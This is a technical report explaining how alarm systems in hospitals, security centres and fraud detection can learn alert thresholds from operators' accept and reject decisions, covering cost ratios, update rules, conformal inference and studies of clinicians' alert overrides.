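# Alarms that learn their thresholds from operators' accept and reject decisions

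## What does an alert threshold do, and why would a system learn it from operators?

An alerting system monitors a stream of cases and notifies a human operator when one may be dangerous. The cases can be hospital prescriptions, connections on a company's computer network, or pairs of aircraft on converging paths. For each case, the system computes a risk score, a number that rises with the estimated chance of danger, and compares it with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the system issues an alert, a message that notifies the operator of a possible danger. (An alarm is an urgent alert.) If the score is below it, the operator sees and hears nothing.

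An engineer, a hospital committee, or an operator with a settings menu often chooses the threshold. Some systems instead adjust it based on how operators respond to alerts, issuing fewer when operators keep dismissing them and more when operators keep acting on them. The possible benefits and risks of this are easier to see after considering a fixed threshold.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences

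A case is either dangerous or safe, and the system either issues an alert or stays silent. An alert is a hit if the case is dangerous and a false alarm if it is safe. Silence is a miss if the case is dangerous and a correct silence if it is safe.

Signal detection theory, a method from the 1940s for analysing such decisions, represents the scores of safe cases and of dangerous cases as two overlapping bell curves. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) apply it to warnings in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*. Because the curves overlap, no threshold fully separates the two groups. Lowering the threshold catches more dangers but also flags more safe cases, and raising it does the reverse. Plotting the share of dangers caught against the share of safe cases flagged, for every possible threshold, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the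 threshold moves the system along the ROC curve, and raising that curve requires a score that puts the two bell curves further apart. Learning a threshold therefore changes the system's mix of errors but doesn't make it better at telling danger from safety.

If 100 of 10,000 cases are dangerous, the base rate, the share of all cases in which the danger is present, is 1%. A system that catches 90 of the 100 dangers and also flags 5% of the 9,900 safe cases issues 585 alerts, of which 90 are true and 495 are false. Its precision, the share of alerts that are true (doctors call this positive predictive value), is 90/585, or about 15%. The middle row of the table shows these numbers. The other two rows show what the same detector would do at a higher and a lower threshold if its scores follow bell curves of equal width.

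| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 73 | 27 | 99 | 9,801 | 42% |
| As in the example | 90 | 10 | 495 | 9,405 | 15% |
| Lower | 97 | 3 | 1,485 | 8,415 | 6% |

An operator who investigated every alert in the middle row and never made a mistake would reject 495 of 585, about 85%, even though the detector is good. The absence of an alert is very reliable, since only 10 of the 9,415 cases without one are dangerous, roughly one in 940.

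Most alerts are false mainly because attacks are rare. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a hypothetical small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 are hostile. Even a detector that caught every hostile record could flag no more than about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alerts were to be true. With 100 false alarms a day and two intrusions, precision falls to about 2%. It can be lower still in real installations. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large security operations centre (the team that watches an organisation's network for attacks), where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked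 to a true attack.

By contrast, Douer and Meyer (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019) gave students in a laboratory a much cruder detector. It caught 69% of defective items and flagged 31% of good ones. Its precision was still 60%, because 40% of the items were defective.

### Where the threshold should sit

Which row of the table is best depends on what the errors cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a case is dangerous, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a miss, and count correct decisions as free. Issuing an alert has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Silence has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. The alert is the cheaper choice when

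$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. The standard source for this rule is *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which also explains the counterintuitive consequence that it can be right to act as if something is true when it probably isn't. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

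If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. An alert that just clears it is right once in a hundred times but is still worth issuing. Alerts are right more often than that on average, because many cases score well above the threshold. With the detector from the table, the best setting at this ratio is slightly below the middle row. It catches about 93 dangers and issues about 710 false alarms, a precision of about 12%. A high rejection rate alone therefore does not show that a threshold is too low, since even a perfect operator would reject about 88% of alerts at the ideal threshold, more than at the example's original setting.

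Published cost ratios vary widely. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, treat a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm and get a threshold of 0.09. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), on the allocation of donated kidneys, treats a miss as half as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of two-thirds. In the mammography example in *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021), a missed cancer costs about 10 times as much as a false positive on average, counting work-up costs and liability claims, but 82 times as much in the worst scenarios. Planning for the worst scenarios gives a threshold of 1.2% and a precision of about 3%, while putting the average ratio into the simple rule gives a threshold of 9%. The images and the algorithm are the same in both cases, and the thresholds differ more than sevenfold because of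 a choice about how much weight to give the worst scenarios.

The rule also needs a calibrated score, one that matches the real probability of danger. For example, about 5% of cases scored at 0.05 should turn out to be dangerous. Many scores are not calibrated. Elkan notes that one common family of classifiers ranks cases well but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and recommends finding the working threshold empirically. If attacks later become half as common and nobody corrects the model, even scores that were calibrated will all be too high.

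Designers who cannot quantify the harm of a missed danger sometimes set a limit on false alarms and catch as many dangers as they can within it. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) does this for a system that warns drivers of hazards they cannot see. Allowing false alarms in 1%, 2% or 5% of hazard-free time windows produced 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour, respectively. These figures are rough because the hazard-free recordings lasted only about six minutes, but they show that a low error rate can still mean frequent false alarms for the driver.

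### What operators do with an alert

An operator accepts an alert by confirming it or acting on it, and rejects it by dismissing or overriding it ("override" is the usual word in hospitals). The acceptance rate is the share of issued alerts that operators accept. An operator can also ignore an alert, giving no response, or postpone it until later.

Real interfaces divide these categories differently. At the hospital studied in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026), a drug allergy alert halts the prescription until the doctor either agrees with it or overrides it and picks a reason, so the doctor cannot ignore it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined a high blood pressure alert for kidney patients, which doctors could accept, override or postpone.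 Of 1,243 alerts, doctors overrode 59.6% and postponed 14.6% with a "remind me next visit" button. Clicking "accept" only put the recommended orders in a basket, and doctors signed about a third of them. A system that counted clicks would therefore have recorded many acceptances that led to no order from the alert.

Security teams are freer to ignore alerts, so Ndichu and colleagues keep a separate measure, the uninvestigated rate, for alerts on which no analyst reached a decision. With bedside alarms, ignoring is harder to distinguish from rejecting. In interviews for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025), one intensive-care nurse described silencing a long-stay patient's repeating alarm without checking on the patient. A log would record a button press, much as it would if the nurse had looked and found nothing wrong.

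Accepting and rejecting are responses to single alerts, but operators also form habits towards the system as a whole. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) divides these habits into compliance and reliance. Compliance is responding when the alarm sounds: the operator drops the current task and turns to the possible danger. Reliance is staying with other work when the alarm is silent, in the belief that it would have sounded if anything were wrong. Douer and Meyer describe the two as somewhat independent. A system that learns from accepts and rejects records only compliance, because operators have no alert to accept or reject when the alarm is silent.

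Researchers have not agreed on a definition of alarm fatigue, but a working one is a weaker or slower response to alarms after many that needed no action. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many described it only loosely or not at all. They also counted 27 ways of measuring it. The mechanism is also in dispute. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations using records from 112 primary care clinicians. One is overload, where people get more alerts than they can sort through. The other is desensitisation, where they stop noticing an alert they have seen too often. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood that a clinician would accept any given reminder, which fits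 overload. Acceptance of six newly launched reminders did not decline over the following months, which counts against desensitisation. The data are observational, and the test of desensitisation used only six reminders. Still, if overload is the main problem, cutting uninformative alerts should help more than redesigning them.

### Why designers want thresholds that adapt

Many clinical alerts could be cut. Masud and colleagues counted 101,492 drug allergy alerts at their hospital in 2023, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The override rate there for all alerts that interrupt work was 81.3%, and a recent review of allergy alerts elsewhere found rates from 44% to 97%. In intensive care, *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) cites about 820 device alarms per patient per day. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large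 Datasets* (2025) draws on studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms were actionable, meaning that someone should intervene within a set time to prevent or counter a deterioration.

Clinicians override some alerts less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how their bodies process these drugs. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology, though both groups were small. Differences like these are one reason to doubt that a single threshold suits a whole hospital.

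Operators look like a good source for the right threshold. To apply the cost rule, a designer needs calibrated probabilities and a figure for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and often has neither. Operators' decisions seem to supply what is missing. Suppose doctors on a ward regularly accept alerts with a 5% chance of danger and reject those with a 2% chance. They are behaving as though a miss is somewhere between 19 and 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and nobody had to agree on a figure first. The decisions are also plentiful, cost almost nothing to collect, and arrive within minutes, while proof that a danger was real may take weeks or never come.

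This reading assumes that the doctors have no information beyond the score. If they look at the patient first, they respond to whether the alert is actually true, and at the correct 1% threshold they will reject 99 of every 100 marginal alerts. A system that raised its threshold whenever operators rejected most of its alerts would then rise above the correct setting, and each increase would suppress some true alerts along with the false ones. How far the threshold rises depends on the update rule, the formula that turns accepts and rejects into a new threshold.

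### Three things called "adaptive"

Engineers and clinicians use "adaptive threshold" for three different arrangements, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

Some methods set alert thresholds from data without using operators' responses. Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017), in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, worked with about 2,500 detectors on a simulated network, each with a constantly changing model of normal traffic. Their method flags an event when the model gives events at least that unusual a total probability below some small number. If the model fits the traffic, the expected share of flagged events cannot exceed that number, whatever the distribution of the data. This controls the number of alerts. Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues (2019), in *Fire Now, Fire Later*, tune alarm thresholds on logs of finished cases, such as unemployment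 benefit claims, and let the threshold change as a case progresses. Their system learns from how cases ended and from a stated cost model.

People change other thresholds by hand, so whoever changes one knows that it has changed. A nurse may widen the heart-rate limits for an athlete with a naturally slow pulse. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (2025) names limits that do not match the patient's condition as the primary cause of false alarms in intensive care. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* (2026) reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has a safety goal that calls for policies on alarm settings and on changing them.

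The last arrangement, and the only one the rest of this report covers, is a threshold that the system learns from accepts and rejects. A doctor who overrides an alert is trying to finish a prescription, and may not know that the click also affects which alerts appear next month. Software of this kind already exists in hospitals. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) lists several proposed remedies for alert fatigue, including alert suppression that learns each prescriber's pattern of responses, though its feasibility has so far been shown only in single-site studies.

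## How can accepts and rejects be turned into a new threshold?

### Moving the threshold a step at a time

The simplest update rule moves the threshold slightly after every response. The designer picks a step size $s$ and a target acceptance rate $T$. Each reject raises the threshold by $sT$, and each accept lowers it by $s(1-T)$. If operators accept a share $a$ of the alerts, the average movement per alert is

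$$(1-a)\,sT - a\,s(1-T) = s(T-a).$$

The threshold rises while operators accept less than the target fraction $T$ of alerts, falls while they accept more, and settles where the acceptance rate equals $T$. With $s=0.02$ and $T=0.5$, each reject adds 0.01 and each accept subtracts 0.01. A perfect operator would accept 15% of the alerts from the example detector in the previous section, so the threshold would rise by 0.007 per alert on average.

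Raising the threshold by one percentage point after each reject is a large change if the score is a probability. Suppose the right threshold is 1%. One reject raises it to 2%, which halves the weight that the system in effect gives to a miss, and ten rejects in a row raise it to 11%. Designers can avoid this by adjusting the threshold on a logarithmic scale, so that each response changes it by a fixed proportion.

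Raginsky, Willett and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Noise and Limited Feedback*, published a step rule with a mathematical guarantee. Their threshold moves by a fixed step only after a mistake, towards fewer alerts after a false alarm and towards more after a miss, and it cannot leave a range chosen in advance. If the user reports every mistake, the number of mistakes over $N$ observations exceeds the loss of the best fixed threshold, chosen with hindsight, by at most the width of the range times $\sqrt{N}$. The excess per observation therefore shrinks towards zero. (The "loss" here is a standard stand-in that is never smaller than the number of mistakes.)

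They also tested the rule on simulated data with 1,000 observations, 75 of them anomalies. A simulated user, rather than a real operator, responded to every alert and reported 20% of the misses. The rule made 34 errors (3 false alarms and 31 misses), compared with 46 for the best fixed threshold.

This version needs the reported misses because, without them, only false alarms would move the threshold, always towards fewer alerts, until it reached the end of its range. The accept/reject rule avoids this by moving the threshold towards more alerts after each accept, although an accept gives no information about dangers the system missed.

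### Counting responses to each alert type

Another method counts accepts and rejects separately for each alert type, such as a warning about one pair of interacting drugs. The system starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each acceptance rate is before any responses arrive. A uniform prior makes every rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible. After $k$ accepts and $r$ rejects, Bayes' rule turns this prior into a Beta$(k+1,\,r+1)$ distribution, whose average is $(k+1)/(k+r+2)$.

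After 20 rejects in a row, the average is 1/22, or 4.5%. The 95% upper bound $u$, the rate that the true acceptance rate has only a 5% chance of exceeding, is still about 13%:

$$(1-u)^{21} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.133.$$

Bringing the bound below 1% takes 298 rejects without a single accept. One accept along the way raises the total to about 470 alerts.

These numbers are a problem for rare dangers. Suppose an alert type is true 1% of the time and operators accept exactly the true alerts. There is then an 82% chance that they reject all of the first 20. A system that switched off any alert type after 20 straight rejects would probably switch this one off, even if a miss were 500 times as bad as a false alarm. If the alert appears once a week, collecting 298 responses takes almost six years.

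A less strict system could use the average instead of the upper bound, since the cost rule in the previous section needs only the expected probability of danger. With a uniform prior, the average falls below 1% after 99 straight rejects. But an alert type that is true 2% of the time has about a one in seven chance of getting 99 straight rejects, and it is well worth keeping at a cost ratio of 99.

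The *Thresholding User Guide* documents open-source software from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers. The software applies Bayesian counting to the threshold itself. For each candidate threshold, it uses past labelled scores to estimate the shares of hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences, with a margin of uncertainty. It then picks the threshold with the highest expected value. In one example, a miss counts 20 times as much as a false alarm. The best threshold in that example becomes clear only after a few thousand labelled scores.

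Labels that come only from cases above the threshold give a biased picture of the scores, and the developers found no good way to correct for this. Their software instead alternates between using its best threshold and having people label whatever case comes next. The chance of labelling falls from about 45% at the start to about 5% after 3,600 rounds.

Operators can also have more than two choices. On the IBM cloud service described in *Anomaly Detection in a Large-scale Cloud Platform* (2020), engineers could mark an alert as an anomaly that affected a client, an anomaly with no impact, not an anomaly, or "I am not sure". The same Bayesian method works with these four categories. The extra categories let the system distinguish a real but harmless event from a false alarm, and an unsure answer doesn't have to count as a reject.

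### Predicting the operator's response

A classifier can distinguish between alerts of the same type, which a tally treats alike. It learns from past alerts to predict the operator's response, using facts about the alert, the case and the operator. For each new alert, it estimates the chance that the operator will accept it, and the system suppresses the alerts with the lowest estimates.

*Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes such a classifier, built for shingles vaccination reminders at a New York hospital system as part of a system called SmartCDS. It predicts whether the clinician will interact with the reminder or order the vaccine. Its inputs include the clinician's specialty and recent response rate, and the patient's history of reminders and vaccine orders. Every day, the software retrains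 the classifier and sets a new cutoff so that half of the reminders score below it.

Suppressing a fixed share has an odd consequence. If the hospital improved its rules so that most reminders became useful, the system would still suppress half of them. A cutoff on the predicted probability does not have this problem, and *When to Show a Suggestion* (2023) derives one for the code suggestions that an AI assistant offers programmers. Showing a suggestion wastes time if the predicted chance of acceptance is below

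$$P^* = \frac{\text{time to check it} + \text{time spent waiting for it}}{\text{time to write the code after a reject} - \text{time to edit it after an accept}}.$$

If checking takes 5 seconds, waiting takes none, writing takes 40 seconds and editing takes 15, the cutoff is 5/(40 − 15), or 20%. Programmers' time is a reasonable measure here, because hiding a suggestion only means the programmer has to do some typing. A missed drug alert mainly harms the patient, and measuring the prescriber's time does not capture that harm.

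The researchers tested their method on two weeks of logs from 535 programmers, who had accepted 21.4% of 168,807 suggestions. The method could have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions in the test data, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. They had accepted the other 8.7%, which made up about a fifth of all accepted suggestions. Requiring that operators would have rejected most of the suppressed alerts is an even weaker safeguard when they reject nearly all alerts. At the hospital where prescribers overrode 98.9% of drug allergy alerts, a system could suppress alerts at random and still meet a 98% standard.

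A better safeguard limits the share of true alerts that the system suppresses. Ndichu and colleagues say that security operations centres aim to suppress as many alerts as possible while missing only a small share of malicious ones, typically under 2%. Measuring that share requires accurate labels. If the labels come from analysts' past decisions, an attack that analysts wrongly dismissed does not count as a miss. This concern applies to systems such as AACT, which, according to *CORTEX* (2025), imitates analysts' actions to close harmless alerts automatically and escalate critical ones.

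*The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, a review of hospital systems, covers some classifiers that filter alerts by predicting how the user will respond and others that predict whether the prescription is an error. Both can reduce the number of alerts, but only the first kind learns to reproduce operators' habits.

### Rewarding a system for good thresholds

A system can also learn its threshold through reinforcement learning. It tries different thresholds, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those with higher rewards. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for an accept, $-c$ for a reject and 0 for no alert. An alert then has a positive average reward if the chance of acceptance is above $c/(1+c)$, which is 50% when $c=1$. A classifier with a cutoff gives the same result, so reinforcement learning is worth the added complexity only when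 the current threshold affects what the system can do later.

It does when staff can handle only so many alerts a day. Shen and Kurshan (2020), in *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems*, trained a small neural network to pick one of 11 thresholds each hour for card fraud alerts, with a limit of 500 alerts a day. The network's inputs are the hour, the value of confirmed and of missed fraud, the capacity already used and the current threshold. Its reward for each hour is

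$$(S - L)\times H,$$

where $S$ is the value of the fraud caught, $L$ the value of the fraud missed and $H$ the hour of the day. The factor $H$ discourages the system from using up its capacity in the morning. It also means that a dollar of fraud caught in the 24th hour earns 24 times as much reward as one caught in the first.

The network trained on card transactions from March to September 2016 and chose thresholds for October to December. It ended the year with net savings of $334,158, about 5% more than the best fixed threshold. This was a simulation on historical records with no operators, and false alarms lowered the reward only by using up capacity. The calculation also required $L$, the value of missed fraud, which can't be calculated from accepts and rejects. The simulation assumed that customers reported 10% of the fraud that had triggered no alert, but most hospital alerts have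 no similar source of reports about missed cases.

Designers who cannot write down a reward can train a reward model, which predicts how much people will approve of an output. Ndichu and colleagues describe L2DHF, a security system that learns a reward model from analysts' preferences, though its developers tested it only with simulated feedback.

A model of acceptance can also serve as a reward model, but *When to Show a Suggestion* suggests that it may favour short suggestions. The researchers took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each off at every possible length, and used a model of acceptance to score the fragments. When the program already contained part of the solution, the top-scoring fragment was in the shortest fifth for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token, roughly one word. Programmers accept short fragments more readily because they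 are less likely to contain an error, but short fragments save them little work. An alarm rewarded for acceptance could similarly come to warn more about dangers the operator has already noticed.

### Holding an error rate with conformal inference

None of the methods so far guarantees a particular miss rate. Conformal inference comes closest to offering that. It turns a model's prediction into a set of plausible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the error rate near a target $\alpha$ even when the data change over time. After each case, they check whether the true answer fell outside the set and adjust the working error level:

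$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. In tests on stock prices, the method stayed close to its 90% target through the 2008 financial crisis, when a version without updates failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

Applied to an alarm, the method would keep the share of dangers that the system misses near a target, $\alpha$. After each dangerous case, the threshold would rise by $\gamma\alpha$ if the system had issued an alert and fall by $\gamma(1-\alpha)$ if it had stayed silent. Gibbs and Candès prove that the error rate over $N$ cases is within a fixed multiple of $1/N$ of the target, whatever the data look like. With their settings ($\gamma=0.005$ and $\alpha=0.1$), the guaranteed gap shrinks to one percentage point after about 18,000 cases. Only dangerous cases count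 in the alarm version, so at a base rate of 1% the system would have to monitor about 1.8 million cases. The miss rate may get close to the target sooner, but this isn't guaranteed.

A larger $\gamma$ speeds up adaptation but makes the threshold less stable. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists four later methods that address the choice of $\gamma$.

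The bigger obstacle is that the method needs feedback on every danger, including those for which the system issued no alert, and accepts reveal only the dangers that the system caught. A system that learned from accepts alone would record a perfect detection rate and raise its threshold by $\gamma\alpha$ after each accept until it caught hardly any dangers.

The step rule at the start of this section is the adaptive conformal inference formula with "accept" in place of "error" and $T$ in place of $\alpha$, so it has a similar guarantee for the acceptance rate. As long as the threshold stays between 0 and 1, the acceptance rate over $N$ alerts is within $1/(sN)$ of the target, or within five percentage points after 1,000 alerts when $s=0.02$. This holds whether operators accept because alerts are true or because they click without reading. However, if the threshold rises above every score,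 the alarm issues no alerts, gets no responses and stays silent. Adaptive conformal inference avoids this problem because a level that has moved too far produces errors or successes that push it back.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) points out that most conformal methods that update over time assume the true answer appears after every case. The method in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) sees the true answer only if it is in the prediction set, as when someone searching for a document can confirm the right one only if it is on the list. Alarms provide similarly limited feedback, but a searcher who finds nothing learns that the list failed, while a silent alarm gives no sign that it missed something.

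*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions that return no feedback, a situation closer to that of an alarm that stays silent. In a random share of rounds, its method gives up the prediction and gets the correct answer instead. Over $N$ rounds this share averages $N^{-1/3}$, which is 10% of 1,000 rounds or 1% of a million. The paper also proves that a cleverer choice of rounds cannot improve the worst-case guarantee. The equivalent for an alarm is an audit sample, a random share of suppressed alerts that people check anyway.

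Wrong feedback is also a problem, even when the mistakes are random. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) shows that false reports of errors and false reports of successes cancel out only if they are equally frequent. They usually aren't, because one outcome is more common than the other. Suppose that 15% of alerts are true and operators press the wrong button 5% of the time. The acceptance rate then rises to 18.5%, because there are more false alarms to accept by mistake than true alerts to reject. A step rule would therefore set the threshold too low. If operators dismissed alerts out of habit, it would set the threshold too high.

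### The cost ratio in every acceptance target

Choosing an acceptance target looks like a way to avoid saying how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. It isn't. If acceptance tracks truth, so that operators accept 10% of an alert type exactly when 10% of those alerts are true, a system that suppresses alerts below an acceptance rate $q$ behaves as though

$$\frac{C_{\text{miss}}}{C_{\text{false}}} = \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

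A cutoff of 10% therefore implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. That is close to the ratio of ten that Chowdhury and Tanvir used for missed attacks, but far below the 82 that *Algorithmic Insurance* gives for missed cancers in the worst scenarios. The table applies several cutoffs to the example detector, which monitors 10,000 cases, 100 of them dangerous.

| Suppress alerts with an acceptance rate below | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms | Dangers caught | False alarms | Average acceptance rate |
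|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 93 | 710 | 12% |
| 5% | 19 | 82 | 211 | 28% |
| 10% | 9 | 74 | 111 | 40% |
| 50% | 1 | 46 | 12 | 79% |

The first column, which the cost rule sets, is easy to confuse with the last, which the step rule controls. A designer who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore set the step rule's target $T$ to about 12% for this detector. Setting it to 1% would flood operators with alerts. Setting it to 50% may look neutral, but the detector would then catch only 68 of the 100 dangers, and the choice would imply that a miss is about five times as bad as a false alarm.

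The implied ratio is lower still if operators reject some true alerts. Suppose they accept half of the true alerts and reject every false alarm. Alerts with a 10% acceptance rate are then true 20% of the time, so suppressing everything below that acceptance rate treats a miss as only four times as bad as a false alarm. Suppressing a fixed share of alerts also implies a ratio, but nobody chose it, and it changes whenever the mix of alerts changes.

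A single ratio can also leave out important costs. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues separate the cost of intervening, the cost of the bad outcome, the extra cost of an unnecessary intervention, and the share of the harm that an intervention can still prevent. In their terms, an alert is worth issuing when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{intervene}} + c_{\text{needless}}}{e\,c_{\text{outcome}} + c_{\text{needless}}},$$

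where $e$ is the preventable share. If intervening costs 1, the bad outcome costs 100 and a needless intervention adds nothing, the threshold is 1% when the harm is fully preventable and 2% when only half of it is. Their method puts these costs in writing, where a hospital committee can argue about them.

### Whose responses should set the threshold?

A system can learn one threshold for each person, each group or each alert type. Narrower categories fit people better but provide less data.

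Learning a separate threshold for each specialty can leave too few responses to learn from, as the painkiller alerts from the previous section show. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, the yearly acceptance rate for all clinicians stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024, even though emergency clinicians accepted nearly every alert and rheumatologists fewer than half. Family and internal medicine accepted 48%. A system that suppressed alerts accepted less than half the time would keep them for everyone if it learned from the whole hospital, but family doctors and rheumatologists would lose them if it learned by specialty. Acute care clinicians saw only 29 of these alerts in five years, so collecting 298 responses from them at that rate would take about 50 years.

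Common alerts produce data faster. The 780 clinicians in the records that Chen and colleagues used saw 695,311 shingles reminders in a little over two years, or about 34 a month each. At that rate, an average clinician would produce 298 responses in about nine months. Some clinicians interacted with none of their reminders and others with as many as 92%, so there are individual differences that a personal threshold could reflect. Adding rarer alert types would soon bring back the shortage of data.

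One compromise is to train a single model on everyone's responses and give it information about each person. Chen and colleagues do this by including each clinician's recent response rate as an input. In *When to Show a Suggestion*, adding the programmer's identity and training on each programmer's other sessions improved the predictions only a little. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, rose from 0.780 to 0.795. Knowing what the programmer was doing at the time seems to matter more. In a smaller study of 21 programmers, adding their own descriptions of what they were doing raised prediction accuracy from 62% to 84%.

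A Bayesian tally can share data in a similar way by starting each person at the group's average. Suppose the prior counts as 20 earlier alerts with a 63% acceptance rate. If a new clinician rejects the first five alerts, the estimate falls to 50%. With a uniform prior it would fall to 14%, which might be enough to suppress the sixth alert.

A personal threshold can respond quickly when one person's behaviour changes, but the change may only reflect tiredness. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) uses each expert's recent results to model how their reliability shifts with fatigue and bias, so that a system can decide which cases to hand over. It applies this method to image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection, not to alert thresholds. The method also requires knowing whether the expert was right, which an accept or a reject does not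 reveal. Without that information, a system cannot tell whether a nurse is rejecting more alarms because they have learned which ones are false or because they are tired.

The choice of category also determines which patients are harmed when the system learns a bad threshold. With a personal threshold, a hurried doctor's rejects remove warnings about that doctor's own patients, and colleagues may never notice because their screens still show the alert. A group threshold spreads the effect to patients of careful doctors in the same specialty. A threshold for a whole alert type can remove a warning from the entire hospital, and the operators who see the most alerts have the most influence over it. Family and internal medicine received 43% of the painkiller alerts, so the habits of doctors there would strongly affect which warnings are shown for emergency patients. A hospital-wide change is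 easier to detect, because one person can review a list of suppressed alert types in an afternoon but could not review hundreds of clinicians' separate thresholds for every alert in that time.

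## Does a rejected alert mean a false alarm?

### One acceptance rate, three unknowns

When a danger is rare, most alerts are false, so most rejects are probably correct. However, the acceptance rate depends on the operators as well as on the alerts. Let $v$ be the precision, $q$ the chance that an operator accepts a true alert, and $r$ the chance that an operator accepts a false one. Then

$$\text{acceptance rate} = vq + (1-v)r.$$

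Suppose two hospital wards use the same detector, half of the alerts on each ward are true ($v=0.5$), and staff never accept a false alarm ($r=0$). Staff accept 90% of true alerts on Ward A and 60% on Ward B, so they accept 45% and 30% of all alerts. The wards need the same threshold, but a step rule with a target of 40% would lower it on Ward A until precision fell to 44%, and raise it on Ward B until precision rose to 67%. With the example detector from the earlier sections, the system would catch 71 of every 100 dangers on Ward A and 56 on Ward B, instead of 68 on both. Staff would act on 64 of every 100 dangers instead of 61 on Ward A, and 34 instead of 41 on Ward B.

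An acceptance rate of 30% has other possible explanations. Staff might accept every true alert at a precision of 30%, or accept 60% of true alerts and 20% of false ones at a precision of 25%. A designer who somehow knew $q$ and $r$ could work out the precision from the acceptance rate $a$:

$$v = \frac{a-r}{q-r}.$$

This calculation becomes less reliable as $q$ and $r$ get closer. If they are equal, operators accept true and false alerts at the same rate, so their responses contain no information about which alerts are true.

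A high share of correct rejections does not show that operators can tell true alerts from false ones. If 15% of alerts are true, someone who rejected every alert without reading it would be right 85% of the time. Staff who rejected all of the false alerts but also half of the true ones would be right in 92% of their rejections.

### What reviewers find when they check overrides

Several research groups have asked pharmacists and doctors to judge from patients' records whether overrides of alerts were appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of the alerts, and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. None of these studies involved a threshold that learned, but they test the label that a learning system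 would use, which is the clinician's override.

The lowest figure comes from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014), which studied alerts about drug doses for patients with weak kidneys. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers warnings about interacting drugs in primary care practices near Boston, which had already removed many unimportant warnings. Its reviewers checked eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, 496 in total. The table compares both with allergy alerts from a study of inpatients that Poly and colleagues include. The last two columns are rough estimates, which assume that every accepted alert was true, every appropriate override dismissed a false alarm, and every other override dismissed a true alert.

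| Alert | Accepted | Overrides judged appropriate | Estimated precision ($v$) | Estimated share of true alerts accepted ($q$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney dosing (Cho and colleagues) | 22% | 29% | 77% | 28% |
| Drug interactions (*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*) | 40% | 68% | 59% | 68% |
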